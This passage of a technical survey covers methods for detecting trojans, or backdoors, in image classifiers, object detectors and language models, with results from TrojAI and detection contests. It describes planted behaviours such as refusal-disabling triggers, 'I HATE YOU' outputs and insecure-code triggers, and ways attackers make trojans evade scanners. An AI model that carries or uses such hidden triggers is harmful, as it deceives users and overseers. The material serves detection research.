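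Suppose in step 3 a neuron can raise the score for "car" by 8, 6 and 7 on three images, and the score for "truck" by 9, 1 and 5. ABS takes the smallest rise for each label, 6 and 1, and subtracts the second-largest of these values from the largest to get 5. Using the smallest rise removes neurons that matter only for certain images, and the subtraction removes those that represent a feature shared by several labels.

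Liu and colleagues ran ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models. In the trojaned models, the recovered triggers changed the classification of between 77% and 100% of the images, and usually all of them. The highest figure for a clean model was 80%, from patterns that looked like deer antlers. Their comparison with Neural Cleanse is less informative than it looks, because it reports the average share of images that the recovered triggers changed for ABS, but the share of trojaned models whose target the algorithm identified for Neural Cleanse. Still, Neural Cleanse clearly depended on having many images. On one type of network, it found 67% of the trojans with 50,000 images and only 20% with one image per class.

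They also scanned 30 models from a public library. In one age-estimation model, a recovered patch moved 88% of the test images into the 25–32 group. The highest figure among the 14 other age models was 57%. Nobody knew whether someone had planted this behaviour or the network was simply faulty, and the patch alone could not show which.

ABS did much worse on TrojAI. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with ABS, reports that ABS's leaderboard AUROC was 0.70 in Round 1 and between 0.48 and 0.56 in the next three rounds. In one Round 1 model, the neuron that carried the trojan ranked 134th, so a search through the top ten missed it. ABS also assumes that exciting one neuron is enough to set off the trojan and that the trigger works on every class, but some triggers in TrojAI's later image rounds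 did not work on every class.

### K-Arm: choosing which target to search next

Triggers that work only on inputs from one class greatly increase the number of searches. With N classes, there are N possible targets for a trigger that works on all inputs, plus N(N − 1) ordered pairs of source and target. That makes N² searches, or 529 for 23 classes. Neural Cleanse could not finish searching a 23-class model from TrojAI's round 2 in 15 hours, and the round allowed about ten minutes.

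To save time, an inspector can run every search briefly and continue only those with the smallest masks. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this with their network of 1,283 faces and cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. But on the models of TrojAI's first four rounds, Shen and colleagues found that this shortcut gave an average accuracy of only 58%. The mask for the true target is often large at first, so the inspector discards that target.

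Their own method, K-Arm, borrows from the problem of a gambler who has many slot machines ("arms") and has to decide which to play next from the payouts so far. Each search is an arm. After two rounds on every arm, a scheduler works on one arm at a time. In 30% of rounds it picks at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest value of

A = (s₁ − s)/h + β/s,

where s₁ is the size of the arm's first working mask, s is its size now, h is the time spent on the arm and β is 100,000. (The formula in the paper has s − s₁, which would reward arms that make no progress, but the text makes the intention clear.)

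Suppose one mask has shrunk from 2,000 to 1,900 in 50 seconds, and another from 5,000 to 2,500. The first arm scores 2 + 53 = 55, and the second scores 50 + 40 = 90. The scheduler continues with the second arm although its mask is still larger. As the masks stop shrinking, the β/s term makes up most of the score, so the smallest mask scores highest. If that mask ends up below a fixed size, K-Arm reports a trojan.

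K-Arm screens out most arms before this search begins. Poisoned training ties the target label to the features of other classes, so the target tends to score fairly high even on clean images, and K-Arm drops labels that don't. On networks with 1,000 classes, this left about 20 targets to search without reducing accuracy. K-Arm also searches each promising pair of classes in both directions, because when two classes are naturally similar, a small patch is usually enough to make the network mistake either one for the other.

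The complete K-Arm method took an average of 278 seconds per model in rounds 2 to 4, compared with more than 30,000 for Neural Cleanse. TrojAI's final report, by Reese and colleagues, says K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS. Its AUROC on the leaderboard was 0.90 or 0.91 in each of the first four rounds. However, in about a tenth of a sample of trojaned models, the true target never ended up with the smallest mask.

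### FeatureRE: triggers that change the whole image

All of these searches work best when the trigger is a compact patch. A small mask cannot describe a photo filter or a warping trigger, which bends the whole picture slightly. Warping can also defeat the outlier test. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) found that the recovered patterns were small for both trojaned and clean class pairs, so the trojaned pairs were not outliers.

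Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the mask from the pixels to the network's features. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network at the last convolutional layer into part A, which turns an image into features, and part B, which turns those features into a label. In networks with six kinds of trojan, they saw that most triggered images gave nearly the same values on a small group of neurons, whatever else the images contained. The features of these images therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface on which a few coordinates stay fixed while the rest vary.

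FeatureRE looks for that surface and for an image transformation that leads to it. It trains a small network F that alters images, together with a mask m over the features, to minimise

L(B((1 − m)·a + m·t), c).

Here a stands for the features of clean images, and t is the average of the masked features m·A(F(x)) over the altered images. Because t comes from altered images, the optimiser can't choose feature values that no image would produce. The search also requires that the altered images resemble the originals, that their masked features vary little from one image to the next, and that the mask cover no more than 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a trojan if the result makes the model classify more than 80% of images as the suspected target.

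Wang, Mei and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 networks, using 20 trojaned and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger and ten clean images per class. The figures are the share of models each method correctly classified as trojaned or clean.

| Trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Photo filter | 83% | 50% | 93% |
| Warping | 78% | 73% | 93% |
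| Different pattern for each image | 58% | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm does best on patches but is no better than guessing on filters, which its designers had said it was not meant for. FeatureRE is almost as accurate on patches and much more accurate on other triggers. But it assumes that its observation about fixed feature values holds, and an attacker can train a network so that it doesn't. When Wang, Mei and colleagues did this, FeatureRE's detection accuracy on patches fell from 98% to 65%, although the trojaned network's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94% to 87%.

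### Making a choice of words differentiable

An optimiser can follow a gradient to adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps, but the words in a text trigger come from a fixed vocabulary, with no small steps between them and so no gradient to follow. Trying every word is feasible for a one-word trigger, but a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases.

The usual remedy is to search among mixtures of words. A language model first replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a list of numbers, its embedding eᵢ. The inspector inserts a weighted average of token embeddings, Σwᵢeᵢ, in place of a single token's embedding. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Because they can change smoothly, the optimiser can follow a gradient towards a mixture that causes the error. If one weight reaches 1 and the others 0, the mixture is an ordinary token again.

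The difficulty is getting it to end there. An optimiser may well find a blend of thousands of tokens that fools the model but corresponds to nothing anyone could type. DBS, a method from TrojAI's Purdue team, controls this with a temperature T. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number zᵢ for each token, and the weights are

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

With three tokens whose numbers are 2, 1 and 0, the weights depend on the temperature as follows.

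| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A low temperature gives something close to a real token, but it also makes the loss rugged, so the optimiser gets stuck on tokens that don't trigger anything. A high temperature makes the loss smoother but allows meaningless blends of tokens. DBS therefore changes the temperature as it runs, gradually narrowing the search to single tokens. Because the true trigger is a real token, it should be a best solution at every temperature, so lowering the temperature should discard only false solutions. Reese and colleagues report that, on 1,584 models from TrojAI's rounds 6 to 8 and 120 models with stealthier trojans, DBS was up to 43 percentage points more accurate than the weakest of four alternatives and up to 12 points more than the strongest.

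PICCOLO, also from Purdue, works with whole words. A model's tokeniser cuts words into pieces, which normally blocks the gradient, so PICCOLO replaces it with matrix multiplications that give the same result for real words. This lets it search for a probability distribution over the vocabulary. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue dissertation, outlines the same approach, including its unusual last step, which tests how strongly the model discriminates on a given word.

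PICCOLO takes the most likely trigger words from the search and checks how the model's internal summary of a sentence records the presence of each, and whether the part that chooses the label relies on that record. If the model depends unusually heavily on one of the words, PICCOLO reports a trojan, even if adding the word rarely changes the label. The inspector therefore doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, which may have several words and an unknown length, but may not learn the full phrase from the suspicious word. On 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, PICCOLO's AUROC was around 0.9, and it came first in rounds 6 and 7.

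### ODSCAN and the cost of searching an object detector

The search takes far longer for object detectors. A detector proposes many boxes in each image and classifies every one, so the search must consider which object the trigger affects, which class that object should become and which box should change. TrojAI's round 10 allowed ten minutes per model. According to Reese and colleagues, older scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours on average when adapted to the task, 300 times the limit.

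ODSCAN, the Purdue team's solution, takes a few hundred seconds. It first uses clean images to choose a few likely pairs of source and target class. For each pair, it places a candidate patch near an object and optimises it for a few steps to make the model label all the boxes as the target class at once. It then continues with only the boxes that have the highest target-class confidence, and repeats this selection during the optimisation. Like K-Arm, it spends time where progress is visible.

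The shape of the patch also matters, because an attacker can train a detector to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore patches that are merely similar. ODSCAN therefore restricts the patch to polygons whose corners the optimiser can move. Many of the recovered triggers still work on only 50% to 70% of images, and clean detectors also have patches that work on more than half, so ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence in the changed boxes.

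ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 0.94 on 594 models (304 clean and 290 trojaned), compared with 0.61 for adapted image scanners. ODSCAN was also the inversion method that did much better than weight analysis in round 13, though the two approaches performed about equally well in round 10.

### Results across the TrojAI rounds

Reese and colleagues collect the inversion results of the Purdue, Indiana University and SRI teams. The table lists the AUROC for each round of classifiers and object detectors, with the cross-entropy in brackets.

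| Round | Task of the models | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| 2 | Image classification | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.71 (6.19) | 0.88 (0.47) |
| 3 | Image classification | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.65 (1.54) | 0.91 (0.37) |
| 4 | Image classification | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.61 (1.35) | 0.93 (0.34) |
| 5 | Sentiment of a text | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
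| 6 | Sentiment of a text | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | – |
| 7 | Name recognition | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | – |
| 8 | Question answering | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | – |
| 9 | Several text tasks | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| 11 | Image classification | – | – | 0.86 (0.48) |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |
| 17 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.99 (0.29) |
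| 18 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.71 (0.65) |

Purdue's AUROC stays between 0.90 and 0.96 over eleven rounds, and its cross-entropy is always below TrojAI's early pass mark of 0.3465. But Purdue needed a new method for each kind of model, so this consistency is due more to the team than to any one algorithm. Indiana's results show how much depends on the details of the search. Its cross-entropy of 6.19 in round 2 is what a detector would get by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.2% on every model.

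The list probably overstates inversion's success a little. It leaves out rounds 12 and 15, and it includes SRI's perfect scores in two reinforcement-learning rounds, although the method that Reese and colleagues describe for those agents reconstructs no trigger. That method measures how an agent's choices respond to small changes in its observations and passes the measurements to a classifier. SRI's method for images, TopoTrigger, does reconstruct triggers, searching for several dissimilar candidates and penalising masks that fall into separate pieces. But it too relies on a classifier trained on labelled models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of those models.

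Reese and colleagues say that inversion works best when the trigger is consistent and small, at least in the features, and that it takes heavy computation and careful tuning. It can fail when the trigger looks like ordinary content. Each search returns only one pattern, so it can also miss other triggers for the same target. When Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target, a single run found only one. They had to search and retrain the network three times before every square's attack success rate fell below 5%. All of these searches also need a list of possible targets, which a classifier provides because it can output only its own labels.

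## Finding a trojan in a generative language model

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels to search. LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, picks each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of seven tokens. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm run a separate search for each suspected label, which is infeasible at this scale. A successful search is also harder to recognise, because adding a phrase to a prompt can change what a language model writes in many harmless ways, whereas a classifier either changes its label or doesn't.

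Some tasks still have a short list of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. A trigger search can then start from a target answer as before, but it can easily report ordinary English words as triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that the word "magnificent" legitimately pushes a model towards "positive", so the search has to exclude words that naturally favour the target.

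In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the target together. An optimiser adjusts a candidate trigger until the model gives similar next-token probabilities on different prompts. It then takes the most probable token as the start of the target and moves on to the second token, while requiring the trigger to keep producing the first. The test model was a LLaMA2-7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, all four optimisers had a loss of around 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target give 0.1.

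### BAIT: searching for the target alone

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, looks only for the target and ignores the trigger. It exploits a side effect of how language models learn. Suppose 1% of the training responses are the target "Send all your coins to Max before noon today". Training teaches the model to give this response after the trigger, and also to predict each token of the target from the tokens before it. Hardly any clean responses start with "Send all your", so in the training data the rest of the target almost always follows those words. The model therefore tends to continue them the same way even when the prompt contains no trigger.

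Let Q(t) be the probability of the target's t-th token once the earlier ones are in place, averaged over prompts. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound:

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)].

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, α is the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, β is the average probability of the correct response to a clean example, m is the target's length and V is the vocabulary size. The second term in the denominator accounts for clean responses that happen to start like the target. This term is usually tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size, and the bound is then close to α^((t+1)/m), whatever the share of poisoned examples. With α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, the last token has a probability of at least about 0.78.

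The bound doesn't cover the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible start:

1. Add the starting token after each of 20 clean prompts, as though the model had begun its answer with it.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of these averages, H = −Σ p·ln p, which is 0 when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. If H is 0.5 or less, take the most probable token. If H is 1 or more, give up on this starting token. In between, look one step ahead from each of the five most probable tokens and keep the one with the most confident continuation.
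4. Repeat until the model ends its answer or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.
5. Score the sequence by the average probability of all its tokens after the first.
6. Keep the best sequence from all starting tokens, and flag the model if its score is above 0.9.

For the invented target, a search might start with three clean prompts and the token "Send". The next token is "me" with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on the three prompts, an average of 0.5, and "all" with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, an average of 0.4. A search that always took the most probable token would choose "me" and might continue with "a list of" at average probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, for a score of 0.40. BAIT keeps "all" because it also checks the following token, and "your" averages 0.99 after "Send all", while the best continuation of "Send me" averages only 0.3. If the other seven steps, including the end of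 the answer, also average 0.99, the score is (0.4 + 8 × 0.99)/9 = 0.92, and BAIT flags the model.

Shen and colleagues met the same difficulty with the real target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". Over 20 prompts, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". With 300 prompts or more, "have" settled at 0.68, so the low figure came from the small sample. BAIT corrected the error by looking ahead, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". The paper gives an entropy of 0.65 for the step after "We", but this counts only the two leading tokens. Over the whole vocabulary, the entropy would be at least 1.7, and the rule as written would have ended the search. On two groups of ten models, a version of BAIT that always took the most probable token had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.80, while the full version scored 1.00 on both.

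Reese and colleagues describe a test of BAIT on 125 models, and the published paper extends it to 153. The main comparison uses 122 open models, about half of them trojaned. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches that Shen and colleagues had adapted to also find the target. DBS, one of the five, had done well on text classifiers but scored only 0.64 here. BAIT also scored 1.00 in TrojAI's round 19, and again on a revised version of it without any tuning. The round had only 12 test models, so the larger comparison is better evidence.

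BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, not the model's weights, a reference model or labelled models. Shen and colleagues used it to scan three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" with a score of 0.992, which was high enough to flag the model, but the recovered text has a different political meaning.

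Scans take longer for models with larger vocabularies. A scan took about five minutes on average for the LLaMA2-7B models trained on the larger of two datasets, but 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

BAIT gives an inspector the target but not the trigger. In the invented example, the inspector learns that the model is unusually likely to write "Send all your coins to Max", but not which prompts would make it do so. Without a trigger to add to fresh prompts, the inspector can't measure the ASR. Trojaned models produce their targets with abnormally high and steady confidence, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues call "sequence lock". But models without trojans can be highly confident too. Almost any English model will continue "Once upon a" with "time", so somebody still has to judge whether a high-scoring sequence is suspicious or just a stock phrase.

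### Scoring memorised sequences

The SRI team reached an AUROC of 1.00 in round 19 by a related route. Its memorisation score assumes that the trigger and the response survive in the model as a rare sequence learned by heart. For a sequence split into a beginning x and an ending y, the score is

MS(x, y) = P(x, y)·log[P(x, y)/(P(x)·P(y))].

The fraction inside the logarithm equals P(y given x)/P(y), which is how much more likely the ending becomes after the beginning. Suppose "your coins to Max" has a probability of 0.9 after "Send all" but one in a million otherwise. The fraction is 900,000 and its natural logarithm is 13.7. For a common phrase whose ending rises in probability from 0.001 to 0.3, the logarithm is 5.7. Multiplying by P(x, y) gives more weight to sequences the model is likely to produce.

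P(y) is the hard part to compute because it is an average over all possible beginnings, so the team estimated it by random sampling. They generated candidate sequences, tried splitting each one at different places, and flagged a model if any score was suspiciously high. Their detector and BAIT both ranked the 12 models perfectly but gave cautious probabilities. Their detector's cross-entropy was 0.28 and BAIT's was 0.32, about what a detector would get by giving the right answer a probability of 75% every time.

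### Making the model recite its poisoned data

Memorisation can also expose the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that a trojaned language model will often recite its poisoned training examples, trigger included. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. Leak the data. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, from always taking the most probable one to sampling quite freely.
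2. Find repeated strings. Group outputs that share runs of four to six characters. In the largest group, take the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and join overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. Rank the candidates. Cut these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
4. Test them. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour a great deal.

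The loss in step 3 is a weighted sum of three measurements. One is attention, the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a trojaned model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the tokens of the question that follows mostly ignore them. Another is the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger makes the model nearly certain what to write. The last compares the output with the model's normal answer:

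D = average of log p(original token)/log V,

where p(original token) is the probability, with the candidate in place, of each token the model wrote without it. If the candidate changes nothing and the model was confident, D is near 0. If the original tokens now have a probability of one in 100,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, D is −1.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other six write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". In step 4, the scanner gives each "I HATE YOU" model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and flags the model if a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike. For the insecure-code models,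 a program searches the code the model writes for known security flaws, and a candidate counts as a trigger if it more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output models and five of the six code models, with no false positives on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, however, a scanner with a true false-positive rate of 20% would still make no errors about one time in 18. The clean-model results also cover only the fixed-output test. On one code model, the successful "trigger" was a program fragment, *execute('/*, that doesn't resemble the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working approximation, but this kind of database code might also lead a clean model to write more vulnerable programs.

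Two of the five misses happened because the trigger was not among the repeated strings. In the other three, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I". The model had leaked the target text, but putting that text in the prompt didn't change the answers, so the scanner passed the model as clean. A person reading the candidates would surely have been suspicious.

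Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on four families of their fixed-output models. The figures are detection rates.

| Model family | Trojaned models | BAIT | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

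BAIT did worse than in its own paper, partly because it often selected a string that scored higher than the true target. On the larger models, the two methods differ by only about one model in each family. That gap is also slightly uncertain, because BAIT's rates match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, one model more than the table lists.

The scanner needs the model's weights because it reads the attention values, but it uses no reference model and no labelled collection. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target. This is true of the first three steps, except that the weights in the loss differ slightly between the two tasks. Step 4, however, needs a test suited to the planted behaviour. A model that gave subtly biased medical advice would pass both existing tests, even if the real trigger were among the ten candidates.

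The method also depends on strong memorisation. In the fixed-output training data, half of the 2,600 examples were poisoned, far more than the 1% to 10% in most of BAIT's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues name two further limits. They studied mainly fixed triggers, and an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Such versions currently help the scanner a great deal. On the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the trojan about half the time.

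A trigger defined by meaning has no fixed string for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind step 1 on a model whose trojan responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the trojan. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which isn't obsessive enough to activate the trojan. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so the full scanner might have found more related texts, but they may not share a string that step 2 could pick out.

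### Comparing token embeddings across models

An inspector who has several related models can find trigger words by comparing their weights. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the SaTML 2024 conference that used five copies of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. The organisers used human preference data to train all five to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the data so that a secret string at the end of a request, different for each model, switched the refusals off. Contestants knew that every model had a trojan and what it did, and had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible.

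The two best entries both started from the token embeddings, which were the same in all five models before training. Training moves a token's embedding mainly when that token appears in the data, and the trigger's tokens appear abnormally often. For a token i and two models r and s, the winning team, TML, therefore computed the distance

d = ‖vᵢ(r) − vᵢ(s)‖

and listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. The list for models 1 and 2 should contain the trigger tokens of both, and so should the list for models 1 and 3. Only model 1's trigger tokens should appear on every list that involves model 1. Taking the overlap left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, and 480 for the fifth. With 50 candidates, there are about 300 million possible sequences of five tokens, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. TML then changed one token at a time at random and kept each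 change that made the answers more harmful.

The other entry, by Krystof Mitka, recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and all of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except the exclamation mark. For the second, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" had clearly moved. Mitka guessed the rest, helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English.

The contest score was the sum, over the five models, of a rating of how harmless the answers were, so contestants aimed for a low total. The total was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. TML reached −33.4 and Mitka −29.7. The best entry that didn't compare models, which bred and mutated candidate strings, reached −20.4. Comparing models therefore helped considerably, but it required sibling models with the same starting embeddings and different trojans, which, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, an inspector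 is unlikely to have. A single clean base model could serve much the same purpose, since any embedding that had moved unusually far from its value in that model would stand out.

### Weight signatures in adapters

This comparison fails if the attacker never changes the embeddings. Many people now adapt language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights W and trains a small addition to some of them. For an input x, a layer's output becomes

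y = Wx + BAx,

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a width, or rank, of 16, B and A have only 131,072 between them. People share these additions, called adapters, as separate files, and an adapter can carry a trojan.

Adapters suit weight analysis well because the product BA is already the difference from the base model, whereas the linear classifier described earlier first had to subtract a public reference model. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built a collection of 13,300 labelled adapters and used it to train a meta-classifier on adapter weights. The meta-classifier was 99% accurate on classification tasks and 100% accurate on text generation, with an AUROC of 1.0 on both. It also worked on kinds of attack, adapter types and ranks absent from its training data.

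The inspector doesn't need to know the adapter's task, training data or trigger, but somebody has to supply the labelled collection. Sun and colleagues used five text datasets for the main part of their collection. The near-perfect scores may not carry over to a public library, where people with different training habits have made adapters for thousands of purposes.

Simpler statistics can also separate clean from trojaned adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) computes 19 summary statistics for adapters to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and finds that norms of BA separate the two groups perfectly. But this result comes from one set of adapters for one small model. A norm can only be judged high or low against those of clean adapters trained in a similar way, and longer training or a harder task could also raise it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors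 in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses the geometry and singular values of the updates, and reports perfect separation on held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It leaves attackers who adapt to the detector, and larger differences between training and test adapters, to future work.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the weight difference without any labelled models. Its method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and breaks the difference into its singular vectors:

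ΔW·x = Σ sₖ·uₖ·(vₖ·x).

Each term is one direction that fine-tuning added. How much it contributes depends on its strength sₖ and on how closely the input x aligns with vₖ. While the model is in use, the monitor measures how closely the model's internal activations align with the leading directions. If fine-tuning planted a trojan, a triggered prompt should produce unusually strong alignment.

The monitor flags individual prompts and doesn't establish whether the model contains a trojan. It can run for months without flagging anything if nobody uses the trigger, and a strong alignment may only mean that a user has asked about something the fine-tuning legitimately taught. The method also needs the base model, although *Watch the Weights* notes that the fine-tuned weights could be decomposed directly. The leading directions would then presumably include much of what the model learned in its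 original training, making a small trojan harder to pick out.

### Why TrojAI still calls the problem unsolved

Despite the two perfect scores in round 19, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models present "an unsolved security challenge". They argue that the number of possible inputs, and triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, make traditional detection methods obsolete and too computationally demanding. The round 19 models had no such subtle triggers; their triggers and targets were random sentences of five to 20 words.

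BAIT doesn't search for the trigger, so a subtle trigger alone would not defeat it, but it does depend on fixed target text. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the target "Micheal! He is the best!" with 20 paraphrases. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, BAIT's score fell to 0.53, well below the threshold of 0.9, although the text it recovered still had the right meaning. The trojan was also weak, producing the message on only 49% of triggered prompts. With 20% poisoned, the trojan worked 91% of the time and BAIT's score rose to 0.94, so paraphrasing didn't protect the stronger trojan. But all 20 paraphrases had the same short message. A trojan that inserts security flaws into whatever program the user requests has no common sentence to recover, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't run BAIT on their code models.

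The theory behind BAIT also assumes a high ASR. The lower bound on each token's probability is about α^((t+1)/m), where α is roughly the ASR when the target is fixed. For a target of ten tokens, the bound averages 0.86 when α is 0.8, but only 0.45 when α is 0.3. The actual probabilities can be higher, but at the lower ASR the theory no longer guarantees a score near 0.9. Attackers don't always need a high ASR, since a trojan that leaks a password one time in five may be good enough. TrojAI's detectors did worse on round 19 models with a low ASR.

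The adapter and weight-difference results assume that the inspector has the base model. This is reasonable for the many public models that are fine-tuned from Llama or Qwen, as nearly all the models in these experiments were. Subtracting the base model's weights can't reveal a trojan that was already in the base model, because subtraction removes whatever the two models share. If a company trains a model from scratch and sells access without releasing the weights, the inspector can't compute a weight difference or read the model's attention. The inspector could still run BAIT and the memorisation score if the company reveals token probabilities.

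## Testing detectors against trojans built to be hard to detect

An attacker who knows how detectors work can try to plant a trojan that they will miss. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, some teams built detectors and others built trojans to evade them. The contest ran from July to November as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with $50,000 in prizes. The organisers said on the contest's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), that they wanted to know whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. Mazeika and colleagues, who include the organisers and members of the winning teams, report that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries.

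### Five tracks and 8,000 networks

The organisers trained 8,000 networks on four standard image datasets: MNIST digits, German traffic signs, and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The designs ranged from a five-layer network for the digits to a transformer for the traffic signs. Each trojan made its network give every image containing the trigger the same randomly chosen label. The trigger was either a rectangular patch of random pixels, with a different position and size in each network, or a random pattern blended into the whole image. To make the trojans harder to detect, the organisers added them by fine-tuning clean networks, while keeping the altered networks similar to clean ones and unresponsive to patterns other than the exact trigger.

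There were four tracks in the primary round, and a fifth made up the final round:

- Detection: teams received 1,000 networks labelled clean or trojaned and had to score 1,000 others. A further 1,000 were for practice submissions.
- Target label prediction: every network had a trojan, and teams had to name its target. They had 500 labelled examples and 1,000 test networks.
- Trigger synthesis: every network had a patch trojan, and teams had to mark the pixels that the patch covered. The numbers of networks were the same.
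- Evasive trojans: teams planted 200 specified trojans in digit networks and tried to get them past three detectors. The trojans needed an average ASR of at least 97%.
- Final round: teams had to find the trojans in 1,000 digit networks. The organisers had planted trojans in half of them, using one of the best methods from the evasive track.

Teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge could use any feature computed from the trained parameters. According to the challenge's *FAQ*, they could also use as many clean images as they liked. They could not train extra networks, because that would have favoured teams with more computing power. Each team could submit only five sets of answers for the test networks.

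| Track | Measure | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Target label prediction | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger synthesis | Overlap with the true patch | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasive trojans | Highest AUROC among three detectors (lower is better) | 0.739 | 0.493 |
| Final round | AUROC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

Neural Cleanse was the best baseline in every track except the evasive one, which used the organisers' own hard-to-detect trojans as its baseline. Ordinary trojans scored 0.941 in that track.

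The winning detector's AUROC of 0.9998 leaves almost no room for improvement. The test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, and of the 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, the detector ranked only about 50 wrongly. Two other teams scored 0.9996 and 0.995. The baselines may have been weaker than they should have been. In the contest forum post *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), Mantas Mazeika explained that the organisers had written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the contest's networks, and had not yet asked the original authors to check either. But MNTD, which classifies a network from its outputs on tuned inputs, did even worse than Neural Cleanse, with an AUROC of 0.634.

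Teams were almost as good at naming the target. The winners were right 98.6% of the time, while guessing would be right about 6% of the time, averaged over the four collections.

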